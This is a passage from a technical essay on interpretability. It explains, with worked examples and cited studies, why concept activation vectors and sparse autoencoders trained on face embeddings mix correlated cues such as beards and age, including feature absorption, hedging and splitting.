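Some of these correlations would appear in almost any collection of photographs, while others exist only because of how people built a particular dataset. In any large set of faces, almost all the beards will be on men. But the shared earrings in the invented bindi example would disappear if someone photographed ten other women. Many correlations have both causes. Women generally wear lipstick more often than men, but female celebrities at public events probably wear more of it than other women do, which would make the correlation stronger in CelebA than in FFHQ.

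The difference matters because a model can use one cue in place of another only while the two occur together. Shen and Liu give the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of black dogs and white cats. It will confidently label a white dog as a cat, because colour separated the two animals perfectly during training.

The constructed dataset shows how this works with a weaker correlation. A rule that calls every older face bearded would correctly flag 60% of the bearded faces and wrongly flag 20% of the beardless ones, so it would seem to detect beards. In a new dataset with the same share of older faces, but with beards equally common at every age, the rule would flag 28% of both groups, which is no better than guessing.

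A researcher can test whether a correlation holds elsewhere by measuring it again in a dataset that other people collected differently. The labels in MAAD-Face show groupings similar to CelebA's, but this is weak confirmation because they come from classifiers trained on CelebA and LFW. In the bias study, Terhörst and colleagues report that lipstick, earrings, heavy makeup and youth correlate positively with arched eyebrows and wavy hair, and negatively with "male" and "bags under eyes". If a classifier had learned to use a feminine face as evidence of lipstick, it would reproduce CelebA's correlation in the new photographs, whether or not the women in them wore lipstick. Discarding uncertain predictions could strengthen the correlation if the classifier was least confident about unusual combinations. Hand-labelling a sample of FFHQ would be a better test.

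Editing an image can break even a correlation that holds almost everywhere. Shen and Liu used two systems to add beards to photographs of women, a combination absent from their training data. VAE-GAN, an earlier image generator, also made the women's hair much shorter, presumably because most of the bearded faces in its training data had short hair. Shen and Liu's own system, which learns only the changes to make to a photograph, added the beards and left the hair almost unchanged.

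## Why does a direction fitted to labels pick up correlated cues?

A concept activation vector (CAV) can pick up an extra cue from the labelled images, much as VAE-GAN shortened women's hair when it added beards. This can happen even if the network stores the concept and the extra cue separately. A simple model of an embedding shows how much of the extra cue the CAV picks up.

Suppose a network builds each embedding by adding up one direction for every cue in the image, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes:

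x = m + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + noise

Here x is the embedding and m is a fixed starting point. Each cue has a direction d and a value z, which is 1 if the image shows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The noise is all the variation between photographs that is unrelated to the cues. We first assume that the cue directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the network itself doesn't mix the cues.

### The difference between two averages

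The simplest CAV for beards is the average embedding of bearded faces minus the average embedding of beardless ones. The noise averages out, and m cancels. Each remaining cue contributes its direction multiplied by the share of faces that show it, so the subtraction leaves

A concept activation vector (CAV) fitted to beard labels equals the beard direction plus a contribution from every other cue. Each contribution is the cue's own direction multiplied by the share of bearded faces that have the cue minus the share of beardless faces that have it. The CAV therefore picks up any cue that is more common in one group than in the other.

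In the table of 1,000 faces from the previous section, 60% of the bearded faces are older, compared with 20% of the others. The weight on age is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the CAV is d(beard) + 0.4 d(age), a weighted sum of two cues, although the labels record only beards. Compared with a younger beardless face, a beard raises the activation by 1, age by 0.4, and both together by 1.4. A larger sample would reduce the noise but would not change the weight of 0.4.

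The weights can be larger in real data. In a random CelebA sample examined by Wu and colleagues, about 44% of the faces were labelled "male" and about 16% counted as bearded. If all the bearded faces belong to men, men make up 100% of the bearded group and 33% of the rest, which gives "male" a weight of 0.67. Each concept's contribution also depends on how far it shifts the embedding. If sex shifted the embedding twice as far as a beard did, a CAV labelled "beard" would have a larger component for sex (1.33) than for beard (1).

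The sum also includes unlabelled cues. In the invented bindi dataset, three of ten women always wear the same earrings. If nobody else in the dataset wore them, those earrings would have a weight of 0.3 in a bindi CAV.

An age CAV picks up beards for the same reason. About 43% of the older faces in the table have beards, against 11% of the younger ones, so the age CAV is d(age) + 0.32 d(beard). The beard CAV and the age CAV have a cosine similarity of 0.63 because each contains some of the other cue. The network's own directions for the two cues are perpendicular, and the labels have a correlation of only 0.36.

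Face autoencoders are networks that compress a face into a short list of numbers and rebuild the face from it. In early work on them, Hou and colleagues averaged these lists separately for 1,000 CelebA faces with an attribute and 1,000 without it, then used the difference between the two averages as the attribute's direction. Their direction for "attractive" correlated positively with the one for makeup and negatively with those for "male" and grey hair, which they described as consistent with human interpretation. But averages taken from CelebA would produce a pattern like this even if the autoencoder stored every attribute separately.

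Hou and colleagues also report that adding a smile left other attributes unchanged. They show this on only a few faces, and smiling was an easy case because its direction was nearly uncorrelated with most of the 12 other directions they compared.

Other researchers treated the correlations as a fault. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) proposed "bias-corrected" attribute directions, which he computed after replicating part of the data. This can work because, in the formula, the weight on age becomes zero if we repeat images of the rarer combinations until older faces are equally common among faces with and without beards. Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019) reported that image generators trained on CelebA carried the bias between attributes into edited faces.

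### What a classifier finds

The more common kind of CAV comes from the weights of a linear classifier. Ridge regression is the easiest version to analyse. It looks for the weights that predict the label with the smallest squared error, plus a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights. This penalty is called regularisation, and it stops the classifier from relying on very large weights. The solution is

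w = (covariance of the embeddings + λI)⁻¹ × (covariance of the embeddings with the label),

where I is the identity matrix. We can rewrite it in terms of cues. Let C be the covariance matrix of the cues, and let e be a list with 1 for beards and 0 for everything else. If the cue directions are perpendicular and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the embeddings' covariance along those directions is C plus the noise variance times I. Their covariance with the beard label is Ce. The classifier's weights on the cues are therefore

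(C + sI)⁻¹ C e,

where s is the noise variance plus λ.

For the 1,000 faces, the variance of the beard label is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and that of the age label is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016. Their covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.064. Inverting the two-by-two matrix and dividing one weight by the other gives

weight on age / weight on beard = 0.064s / (0.16s + 0.02816) = 0.4 × s / (s + 0.176).

| s | Weight on age relative to beard |
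|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.39 |

With no noise and no regularisation, the embedding's position along the beard direction determines whether there is a beard, so age adds nothing and gets no weight. Noise makes some bearded faces look beardless along that direction. Age then becomes useful evidence, because an older face in this dataset is more likely to have a beard. Regularisation also shifts weight onto age, because it penalises squared weights, and two moderate weights on correlated cues incur a smaller penalty than one large weight.

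As s grows, the sI term becomes much larger than C, and the weights become proportional to Ce, whose entries are 0.16 and 0.064. Their ratio is 0.4, the same as in the difference between averages. A classifier finds that difference when the regularisation is very strong.

The 0.176 in the formula is the variance in age that remains among faces with the same beard label. The more closely two cues go together, the smaller this number is, and the less noise it takes for the fitted direction to pick up the second cue. If every bearded face were older and every beardless face younger, the number would be zero, and any noise would give age as much weight as the beard. Noise also matters more when the cues are faint. If both directions were half as long, the same noise would count four times as much, because the result depends on s relative to the squared length.

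Most researchers use support vector machines (SVMs), which fit the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. The exact formula doesn't apply to SVMs, but the limit is similar. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* that with a very wide margin, an SVM's direction becomes the line between the two group averages.

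### Detecting a concept and representing it

For reading an embedding, the classifier seems the better choice, since on correlated data it never picks up more of the age cue than the difference between averages does. But researchers also use CAVs for steering, where they add the direction to an embedding, and a direction that is good for reading can be bad for steering.

Haufe and co-authors drew this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging. They called a classifier's weights a "filter" and the direction in which the signal moves the data a "pattern". Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space* and introduced the pattern-based CAV (the difference between averages). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls the filter the "decoding direction" and the pattern the "encoding direction".

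A classifier and the difference between averages give different directions when two cue directions overlap. Suppose the network writes beards along (1, 0) and age along (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and that beards and age are unrelated in the data, with no noise. A classifier trained to detect beards then finds weights proportional to (1, −0.75), which ignore age completely because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. The difference between the averages for images with and without beards is (1, 0).

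| Direction | Response to a beard | Response to age | Effect of adding it to an embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.56 beard, −0.94 age |
| Difference between averages, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 beard, no change in age |

The classifier's direction detects beards perfectly, but steering with it would make the face much younger as well as add a beard. The difference between averages adds only a beard when used for steering, but as a detector it also responds to older faces without beards. A researcher who asks whether a direction is purely "beard" therefore has to specify whether it will be used to detect beards or to add them.

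According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the filter and pattern are the same only if the embeddings vary equally in all directions. The same work notes that in a sparse autoencoder, a latent's reading direction acts as a filter and its output direction acts as a pattern.

Pahde and colleagues tested the two kinds of CAV on concepts they could add or remove. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. They found the true direction by comparing a network's response to each image with and without the concept. The pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating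 images with the concept from those without it.

They then retrained the skin classifiers with a penalty for using the timestamp's direction. Before the correction, an attribution method assigned 62% of VGG16's decision to the timestamp's pixels. The penalty lowered this share to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with CAVs from four kinds of classifier. On two other networks the choice of CAV barely changed this share, so the practical benefit of the pattern-based CAV depends on the network.

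Pattern-based CAVs can still pick up correlated cues. Their advantage depends on an assumption. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* states that whatever else varies in the data must be independent of whether the concept is present. Age isn't independent of beards in the table, so it stays in the average with its weight of 0.4. Erogullari and colleagues got similar directions for "beard" and "necktie" using pattern-based CAVs. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future research.

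### Averages and classifiers in face generators

Doubinsky and colleagues compared the two methods on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of 512 random numbers into a picture of a face. A direction in the space of those numbers can be used to edit the picture. Adding the glasses direction, for example, should put glasses on the face and change nothing else.

A GAN reproduces correlations in its training photographs. In one generator trained on CelebA images, most of the faces with glasses were older men, while most of those without were young women. The researchers therefore picked 1,000 faces in which every combination of glasses, gender, smile and age was about equally common, and computed all the directions from this balanced sample. They edited 2,000 faces along each direction and scored the results with an attribute classifier. In the table, the first number in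 each cell is the change in the intended attribute and the second is the average change in the others.

| Direction | Glasses | Gender | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, weaker regularisation | 0.326 / 0.118 | 0.500 / 0.080 | 0.382 / 0.011 | 0.136 / 0.113 |
| SVM, stronger regularisation | 0.323 / 0.069 | 0.471 / 0.045 | 0.379 / 0.010 | 0.133 / 0.091 |
| Difference between averages | 0.286 / 0.038 | 0.448 / 0.041 | 0.370 / 0.013 | 0.129 / 0.072 |

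For glasses, switching from the weakly regularised SVM to the difference between averages cut the unwanted changes by about two thirds and the intended change by only an eighth. The researchers also tested a second generator in two spaces. Across both generators, the difference between averages had the smallest side effects in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The SVM's extra side effects must come from something the two formulas leave out. The sample was balanced, and if no two cues are correlated, both formulas give every cue except the labelled one a weight of zero, so they predict no difference between the methods. The most likely cause is the small sample, because a weakly regularised classifier with 512 weights can easily fit chance patterns in 1,000 faces. This result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one, in which more regularisation brought in more age, although the two look like opposites.

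Doubinsky and colleagues recommend averages only for well-balanced data, and they did not compare the two methods on unbalanced samples. The formulas predict that the difference between averages would pick up more of the correlated cues in unbalanced samples, so their result is no reason to prefer it for a CAV fitted to CelebA without balancing. The scores also come from a classifier trained on CelebA, and that classifier may itself confuse attributes that often occur together in the dataset.

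### Red triangles

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tests how the CAVs for two concepts change as the concepts become more correlated. The researchers built Elements, an artificial dataset whose images contain several simple objects with controlled colours, shapes and textures. They trained one network on each of three versions of the dataset and computed CAVs with a linear classifier. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, triangles were the only red objects, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle, and the two CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

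Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if every image with that concept scores higher along the CAV than every image without it. The beard CAV from the table wouldn't meet this strict definition, because a younger bearded face scores 1 and an older beardless one only 0.4. In their experiments, they relied on cosine similarity, which does detect such partial mixtures.

The mixture can mislead a researcher about what a network uses. TCAV, a common test, measures the share of a class's images for which a small step along a CAV raises the network's score for that class. In the version where only triangles were red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of that class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the score to the overlap between the CAVs, since a step along "red" is also a step towards "triangle".

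One argument is that the network probably ignores colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. This shows that it can recognise triangles without red. But every red shape in its training data was a triangle, so it may still have learned to treat red as extra evidence of one. Striped red squares would be a better test.

CAVs for different colours tended to point in opposing directions, so the "red" CAV also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues take this as something the network has built in. The formula for averages gives the same result without any help from the network. Suppose each image has one object in one of three equally common colours. None of the red images contain blue, while half of the others do, so blue gets a weight of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and so does green. Any two colour CAVs then have a cosine similarity of −0.5, even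 if the network's own colour directions are perpendicular. (Elements images have several objects, so the effect there should be weaker.)

For the red triangles, too, the growing similarity could come from the network, from fitting the CAVs, or from both. Each network learned from its own version of the dataset, and the comparison images for the CAVs resembled that version.

The comparison images should be chosen as carefully as the examples of the concept, because the formula subtracts one group's shares from the other's. Nicolson and colleagues saw this effect in a network that detects melanoma. With random images as the comparison, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the researchers instead used images in which experts had marked the feature as absent. However, concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar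 CAVs. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. Both CAVs were fitted to separate images that show blood vessels from images that don't, so both probably contained a large share of "vessels visible".

### If the network itself mixes the cues

The derivations assume that cues add up, meaning a beard moves every embedding in the same way. Suppose the network responds differently to beards on younger and older faces, perhaps because older men's beards are more often white. In the table, the difference between averages becomes 0.4 times the younger beard's direction, plus 0.6 times the older beard's, plus 0.4 times the direction for age. The CAV then mainly reflects the kind of beard most common in the sample. Balancing the sample by age would remove the separate age term, but the CAV would still average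 the directions for the two kinds of beard.

The bigger assumption is that the directions are perpendicular. If the directions for beards and age have a cosine similarity of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the CAV d(beard) + 0.4 d(age) responds to a beard with 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.24 and to age with 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Age therefore counts for about 80% as much as a beard. Balancing the sample removes the 0.4 d(age) term, but the CAV still responds to age with 0.6 because the overlap between the directions comes from the network.

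A classifier can still find a beard detector that ignores age in this situation if there is little noise and the sample includes enough faces with only one of the two cues. This gets harder as the beard and age directions move closer together, because the part of the beard direction that is independent of age shrinks while the noise stays the same. If the directions coincide, no set of weights can distinguish a beard from age. This could happen with red and triangle if they always appear together in the training images, since nothing in training pushes the network to represent them separately.

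Computing CAVs from balanced images helps tell the two sources apart, because any remaining similarity can't come from correlations between the balanced cues. When Doubinsky and colleagues did this, they unexpectedly found that the directions were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap between the four attributes in those generators came from the sample. Age was still hard to isolate. In the generator trained on CelebA images, even the best age direction from the balanced sample changed the other attributes, on average, by more than half as much as it changed age.

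Face-recognition networks may behave differently from GANs. A GAN's input numbers are drawn independently at random, but a recognition network learns its embedding from photographs in which sex, age and beards are correlated, and it is trained only to tell people apart.

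## Why do sparse autoencoders merge cues that occur together?

An SAE can learn a latent that mixes beards with age, even though its training doesn't compare bearded faces with beardless ones the way fitting a CAV does. The training rewards describing each embedding with few active latents, and two cues that usually occur together take fewer latents to describe as a pair than separately.

### What SAE training minimises

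Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the simplest version of the training. It adjusts the SAE to minimise the following loss, added up over all the training examples:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

Here x is the embedding and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between them. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The output directions must all have length 1, because otherwise an SAE could halve every activation and double every output direction, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

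Neither loss term measures whether each latent represents a single cue. The loss is low when a few weakly active latents reconstruct the embedding accurately. A dictionary with one latent per cue often achieves this, so researchers expect SAEs to find single concepts. However, other dictionaries can have a lower loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a network represents "older" and "beard" as perpendicular unit vectors, d(older) and d(beard). If we ignore all other cues, an older bearded face has the embedding d(older) + d(beard). We give the SAE two latents.

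With one latent per cue, both latents have an activation of 1 on this face, so the penalty is 2. The SAE could instead keep the "older" latent and point the other one halfway between the two directions, along (d(older) + d(beard)) / √2. This merged latent reconstructs the face by itself with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases. If beards occur only on older faces, merging therefore lowers the loss on every bearded face and leaves it unchanged on other faces.

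However, the merged latent can only reconstruct a younger bearded face as half "beard" and half "older", which leaves an error of 0.5. The "older" latent can't subtract the unwanted half because activations are never negative.

| Face | Separate latents: error | Separate latents: penalty | Merged latent: error | Merged latent: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no beard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Older, beard | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
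| Younger, beard | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

If λ is 0.1, merging lowers the loss by 0.059 on each older bearded face and raises it by 0.47 on each younger one, so the merged dictionary has the lower total loss if older bearded faces outnumber younger ones by more than about eight to one. (This ignores shrinkage, the penalty's effect of making all activations slightly too small. Including it raises the ratio to 8.4.) The required ratio falls as the penalty gets stronger, from about 85 at λ = 0.01 to just under four at λ = 0.2.

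The best dictionary can lie between these two extremes. If the beard latent's output direction tilts slightly towards age, it supplies part of the age component of every older bearded face. The "older" latent can then be weaker on those faces, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The tilt also causes error on younger bearded faces, but this error grows with the square of the tilt, so a small tilt adds very little.

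With λ = 0.1 and the "older" latent held fixed, the best lean is about 20 degrees at a ratio of eight to one, and the full merge (45 degrees) is best at about sixteen to one and above. In the earlier table of 1,000 faces, the ratio is 1.5 to one and the best lean is about 4 degrees. That lean adds 0.07 of the age direction for each unit of beard, much less than the 0.4 in the CAV computed from averages.

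Merging also affects the "older" latent, which must be inactive on older bearded faces because the merged latent already supplies their age component. A researcher who looks at its top-activating images will see older faces and may name it "older", without noticing that it misses all the bearded ones.

If the FaceMINT latent "Older men, beards" arose in this way, removing the beard from a photograph should activate a separate latent for older faces. The published counts of active latents can't show whether that happened.

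Training other kinds of SAE also encourages merging. Some penalise the number of active latents instead of their total activation. The merged latent then counts as 1 instead of 2, and the break-even ratio at λ = 0.1 falls to five to one. TopK SAEs have no penalty but allow only a fixed number of active latents, so merging two cues frees a place for another latent.

### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found latents with this kind of gap in SAEs for language models. One latent in an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most of these words but inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's output direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but it was active about five times as strongly,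 so it supplied a similar amount.

To check that the model used this component, the researchers removed it from the "short" latent. Switching the latent off then no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They call this phenomenon feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

An experiment reproduced absorption using four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present, and the child latent's output direction contained both features.

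Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average penalty is

p(both) × (2 − δ) + p(parent alone),

which falls as δ rises. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the output directions, so full absorption reduces the penalty on a pair from 2 to 1, compared with 1.41 in the worked example.

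In the proof, the child's latent detects only the child's direction but adds both the child's and the parent's directions to the output. A face latent of this kind would detect only beards but add both "older" and "beard" to the rebuilt embedding. Its activations could make it look like a pure beard feature, but steering with its output direction would also age the face.

Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without its parent. In another test, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent was alone and 0.67 when both were present. The child's latent had an activation of 1.05 with the parent and 0.95 without it. These values match the lean in the worked example, with the child's output direction tilted about 18 degrees towards the parent's.

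Two cues merge more when one rarely occurs without the other, and their correlation may not show how rarely that happens. For example, CelebA has hardly any bearded women, so we would expect an SAE trained on similar photographs to mix "male" into its beard latents more readily than it mixes in age. Its latent for men might also activate weakly or not at all on men with beards. These are predictions, since the absorption experiments used toy data and language models.

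Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent activates in its place.

### Too few latents

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, but reconstruction error can also cause merging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study SAEs with fewer latents than features. If an SAE has a latent for beards but none for age, the beard latent can reduce the error by including some of the age feature. The researchers call this hedging.

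The table of 1,000 faces can be used to calculate how much of the age direction a beard latent will include. Suppose the latent is active at the same strength on every bearded face and on no others, and the SAE can also add a constant to every embedding. The output direction with the smallest error is the average embedding of bearded faces minus that of beardless ones, which is d(beard) + 0.4 d(age). Including age reduces the average error caused by the missing age latent from 0.202 to 0.176. The SAE thus learns the same mixture as a CAV computed from averages, but without labels.

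In toy experiments with two features and a single latent, the latent learned one feature cleanly when the two were independent. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent mixed in about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the features were negatively correlated, it mixed in a negative amount of the second. A stronger penalty could prevent the mixing when the features were only positively correlated, but not in either of these two cases.

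With two latents, the SAE recovered both correlated features. This is consistent with the lean in the worked example, because the penalty weight was only 0.001 and the lean would have been far too small to notice.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' output directions moved along those of the new latents. An old latent that contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. Hedging fell sharply as the SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. They couldn't test larger SAEs because doing so would have taken too much compute.

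FaceMINT also used 65,536 latents, far more than the number of labels in any face dataset. But nobody knows how many features a face-recognition network stores, so we can't say whether 65,536 was enough.

### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE can merge correlated features even when it has enough latents, if too few are active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so an average input contained two. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE that averaged two active latents per input recovered all five features. When the researchers started from this correct dictionary and lowered the average to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the feature correlated with all four.

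They then used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, and allowed only five active latents. The correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, whose latents mixed correlated features, had an error of 2.73. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent. Starting with too many and lowering the number later fully repaired the dictionary, but starting with too few and raising it did not.

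The FaceMINT SAE has 941 active latents for a template of 512 numbers. That seems more likely to be too many than too few, but the right number is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several sparsity levels and measuring the average similarity, ignoring sign, between each SAE's output directions, which requires no labels. Mixing raises this similarity because it makes several latents share components.

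In the toy data, the similarity was lowest at the correct number of active latents. In language models, the minimum was sometimes too broad to identify the best setting, though it could still rule out clearly wrong ones. The researchers think the check is most useful where no labelled tests exist. It could also be run on face templates to help show whether 941 is too many.

### What each type of SAE assumes about the data

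So far we have assumed that every cue is a straight direction. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the type of SAE also determines which concepts it can find. Each latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these SAEs suit concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. If a network stored age along a straight line, one boundary could separate older faces from the rest, but no single boundary could separate middle-aged faces from both younger and older ones.

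A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of latents to be active for each input, so each concept has to occupy its own range of angles in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) adds that TopK SAEs are also built on the assumption that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, a small language model trained on formal languages, and the image model DINOv2 with photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They also built an alternative, SpaDE, which activates a latent according to the embedding's distance from a learned example point. They report that SpaDE's latents were more specific to single concepts and less correlated across concepts. The DINOv2 test is direct evidence from vision, but its concepts were object classes such as dog breeds, so it doesn't show whether SpaDE would separate two cues on the same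 face.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. The choice matters when a property varies gradually. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes how a language model represents temperature along a curve. One SAE latent covers cold weather and another covers extreme heat, but neither represents temperature as a whole.

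Splitting is the opposite of merging, because several latents share one property. Age could be split this way, so that an SAE has no latent for "older" in general, only latents for particular age ranges, each combined with whatever else is typical of faces at that age. The same SAE could also merge age with beards.

Another vision study offers some evidence that SAEs can separate correlated cues. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, an image model that learns from captions. When they suppressed latents for blond hair on CelebA, CLIP became better at classifying gender. If those latents had encoded gender as much as hair colour, suppressing them should have removed useful information about gender. The latents therefore seem to have been at least partly separate from gender, although a latent that mixed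 in a little gender could still have produced a net improvement.

### Does a larger dictionary help?

A larger dictionary reduces hedging, because more features get a latent of their own. But it can also make merging less of a disadvantage. In the worked example, merging was a disadvantage only because the SAE had no latent left for younger bearded faces. If the SAE has one latent for older faces without beards, one for younger faces with beards, and one for older faces with beards, it can rebuild all the faces exactly, with penalties of 1, 1 and 1.41 respectively.

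The total activation for the table of 1,000 faces is 410, compared with 480 for separate "older" and "beard" latents. The merged dictionary now has the lower loss at any ratio and any positive λ. A latent's threshold lets it pick out the older bearded faces even if the network never computed the combination.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one per image. This happens even if colour and shape are unrelated, so a large enough SAE can merge cues that aren't correlated. Correlation does affect which combinations are common enough to be worth a latent.

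Researchers had already noticed that a general latent in a small SAE often becomes several specific ones in a larger SAE, a pattern called feature splitting. In the Gemma SAEs, for example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. This splitting is fairly harmless because the two latents together still cover the general concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the main latent keeps its apparent meaning and fails to activate in only some cases. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

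Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to find out what the larger ones add. Some of these latents reduced the reconstruction error, so they contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased the error because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented. Several of these resembled two or more latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them.

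Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the output directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" expresses each latent as a sum of a few simpler components. For example, the components of an "Einstein" latent included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The components resembled latents from smaller SAEs. The researchers conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not basic units, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

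The same method could test whether the output direction of a latent for older bearded men splits into "older", "man" and "beard". If it does not split, that would be weak evidence of a single concept, because the meta-SAE is also biased towards short descriptions and could keep a common combination together.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to combine the advantages of small and large dictionaries. They train nested groups of latents, and the smallest group has to rebuild the embedding on its own. This pushes general concepts into the smallest group and reduces absorption. However, the hedging study by Chanin and colleagues shows that hedging is worse in the small inner groups. Giving these groups less weight in the loss balanced absorption and hedging almost perfectly in one toy example, but when the child features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

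### Had the network already merged the cues?

The worked example assumed that the network stores age and beards separately, so any merging happened in the SAE. If the network itself had combined them, changing the dictionary might not help, because an SAE can't separate two cues that always move the embedding along the same line.

Face-recognition training could encourage this merging. It rewards similar embeddings for photographs of the same person, whether the similarity comes from the face or from something the person wears. If a woman wears a bindi in every photograph, the bindi helps to identify her. A direction that combines the bindi with features of her face would identify her as well as two separate directions. This is an inference from the training objective, and none of the experiments described so far tests it directly.

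Terhörst and colleagues' results on beards and Leroy and colleagues' results on stable attributes suggest that these networks encode traits that stay the same across a person's photographs. But permanence can't be the only factor, because in the FaceMINT edits, removing a baseball cap changed the template more than removing a beard did, even though people change caps more easily than beards.

A network can encode bindis strongly and still keep them separate from everything else, and training gives it some reason to do so. Many women who wear bindis have faces unlike one another's, and many women with similar faces don't wear them. If someone wears a bindi in only half of her photographs, training pulls the embeddings of the two halves together, which weakens the bindi's effect. The network therefore seems most likely to merge cues that stay constant for each person and appear mainly on people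 who look alike in other ways.

Researchers could look for such merging without an SAE by computing the average embeddings of older and younger men with and without beards, then comparing the change that a beard makes in each age group. If the network adds the two cues, the two changes should be the same. If it has a separate direction for the combination, the change in older men should include a component missing in younger men. The beards in the two groups would need to have similar colours.

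This comparison can't detect two cues that share a direction, because their effects would still add up. To test for a shared direction, researchers could train a beard classifier only on older men and test it on younger men. If it worked well in both groups but gave beardless older men higher beard scores than beardless younger men, its direction would overlap with age. They could then search for a direction that detects beards in both groups and doesn't vary with age. Finding one would show that the network kept enough information to separate the cues, even if the SAE merged them.

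If the same "beard" component appeared in a meta-SAE's decomposition of latents for older men, younger men and particular individuals, the network would probably be representing beards in much the same way across different faces, and the SAE would be creating the combinations.

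## Can the images that activate a feature show whether it is one concept?

The images that activate a feature most strongly can suggest a name for it, but they tend to show its cues together and in an obvious form. To see how the feature responds to a single cue, researchers need images that activate it more weakly and images that don't activate it at all.

### What the top images leave out

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that top examples can be misleading, because different datasets can each suggest a different convincing name for the same unit. They examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated single units in the language model BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described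 people taking things out of bags and pockets.

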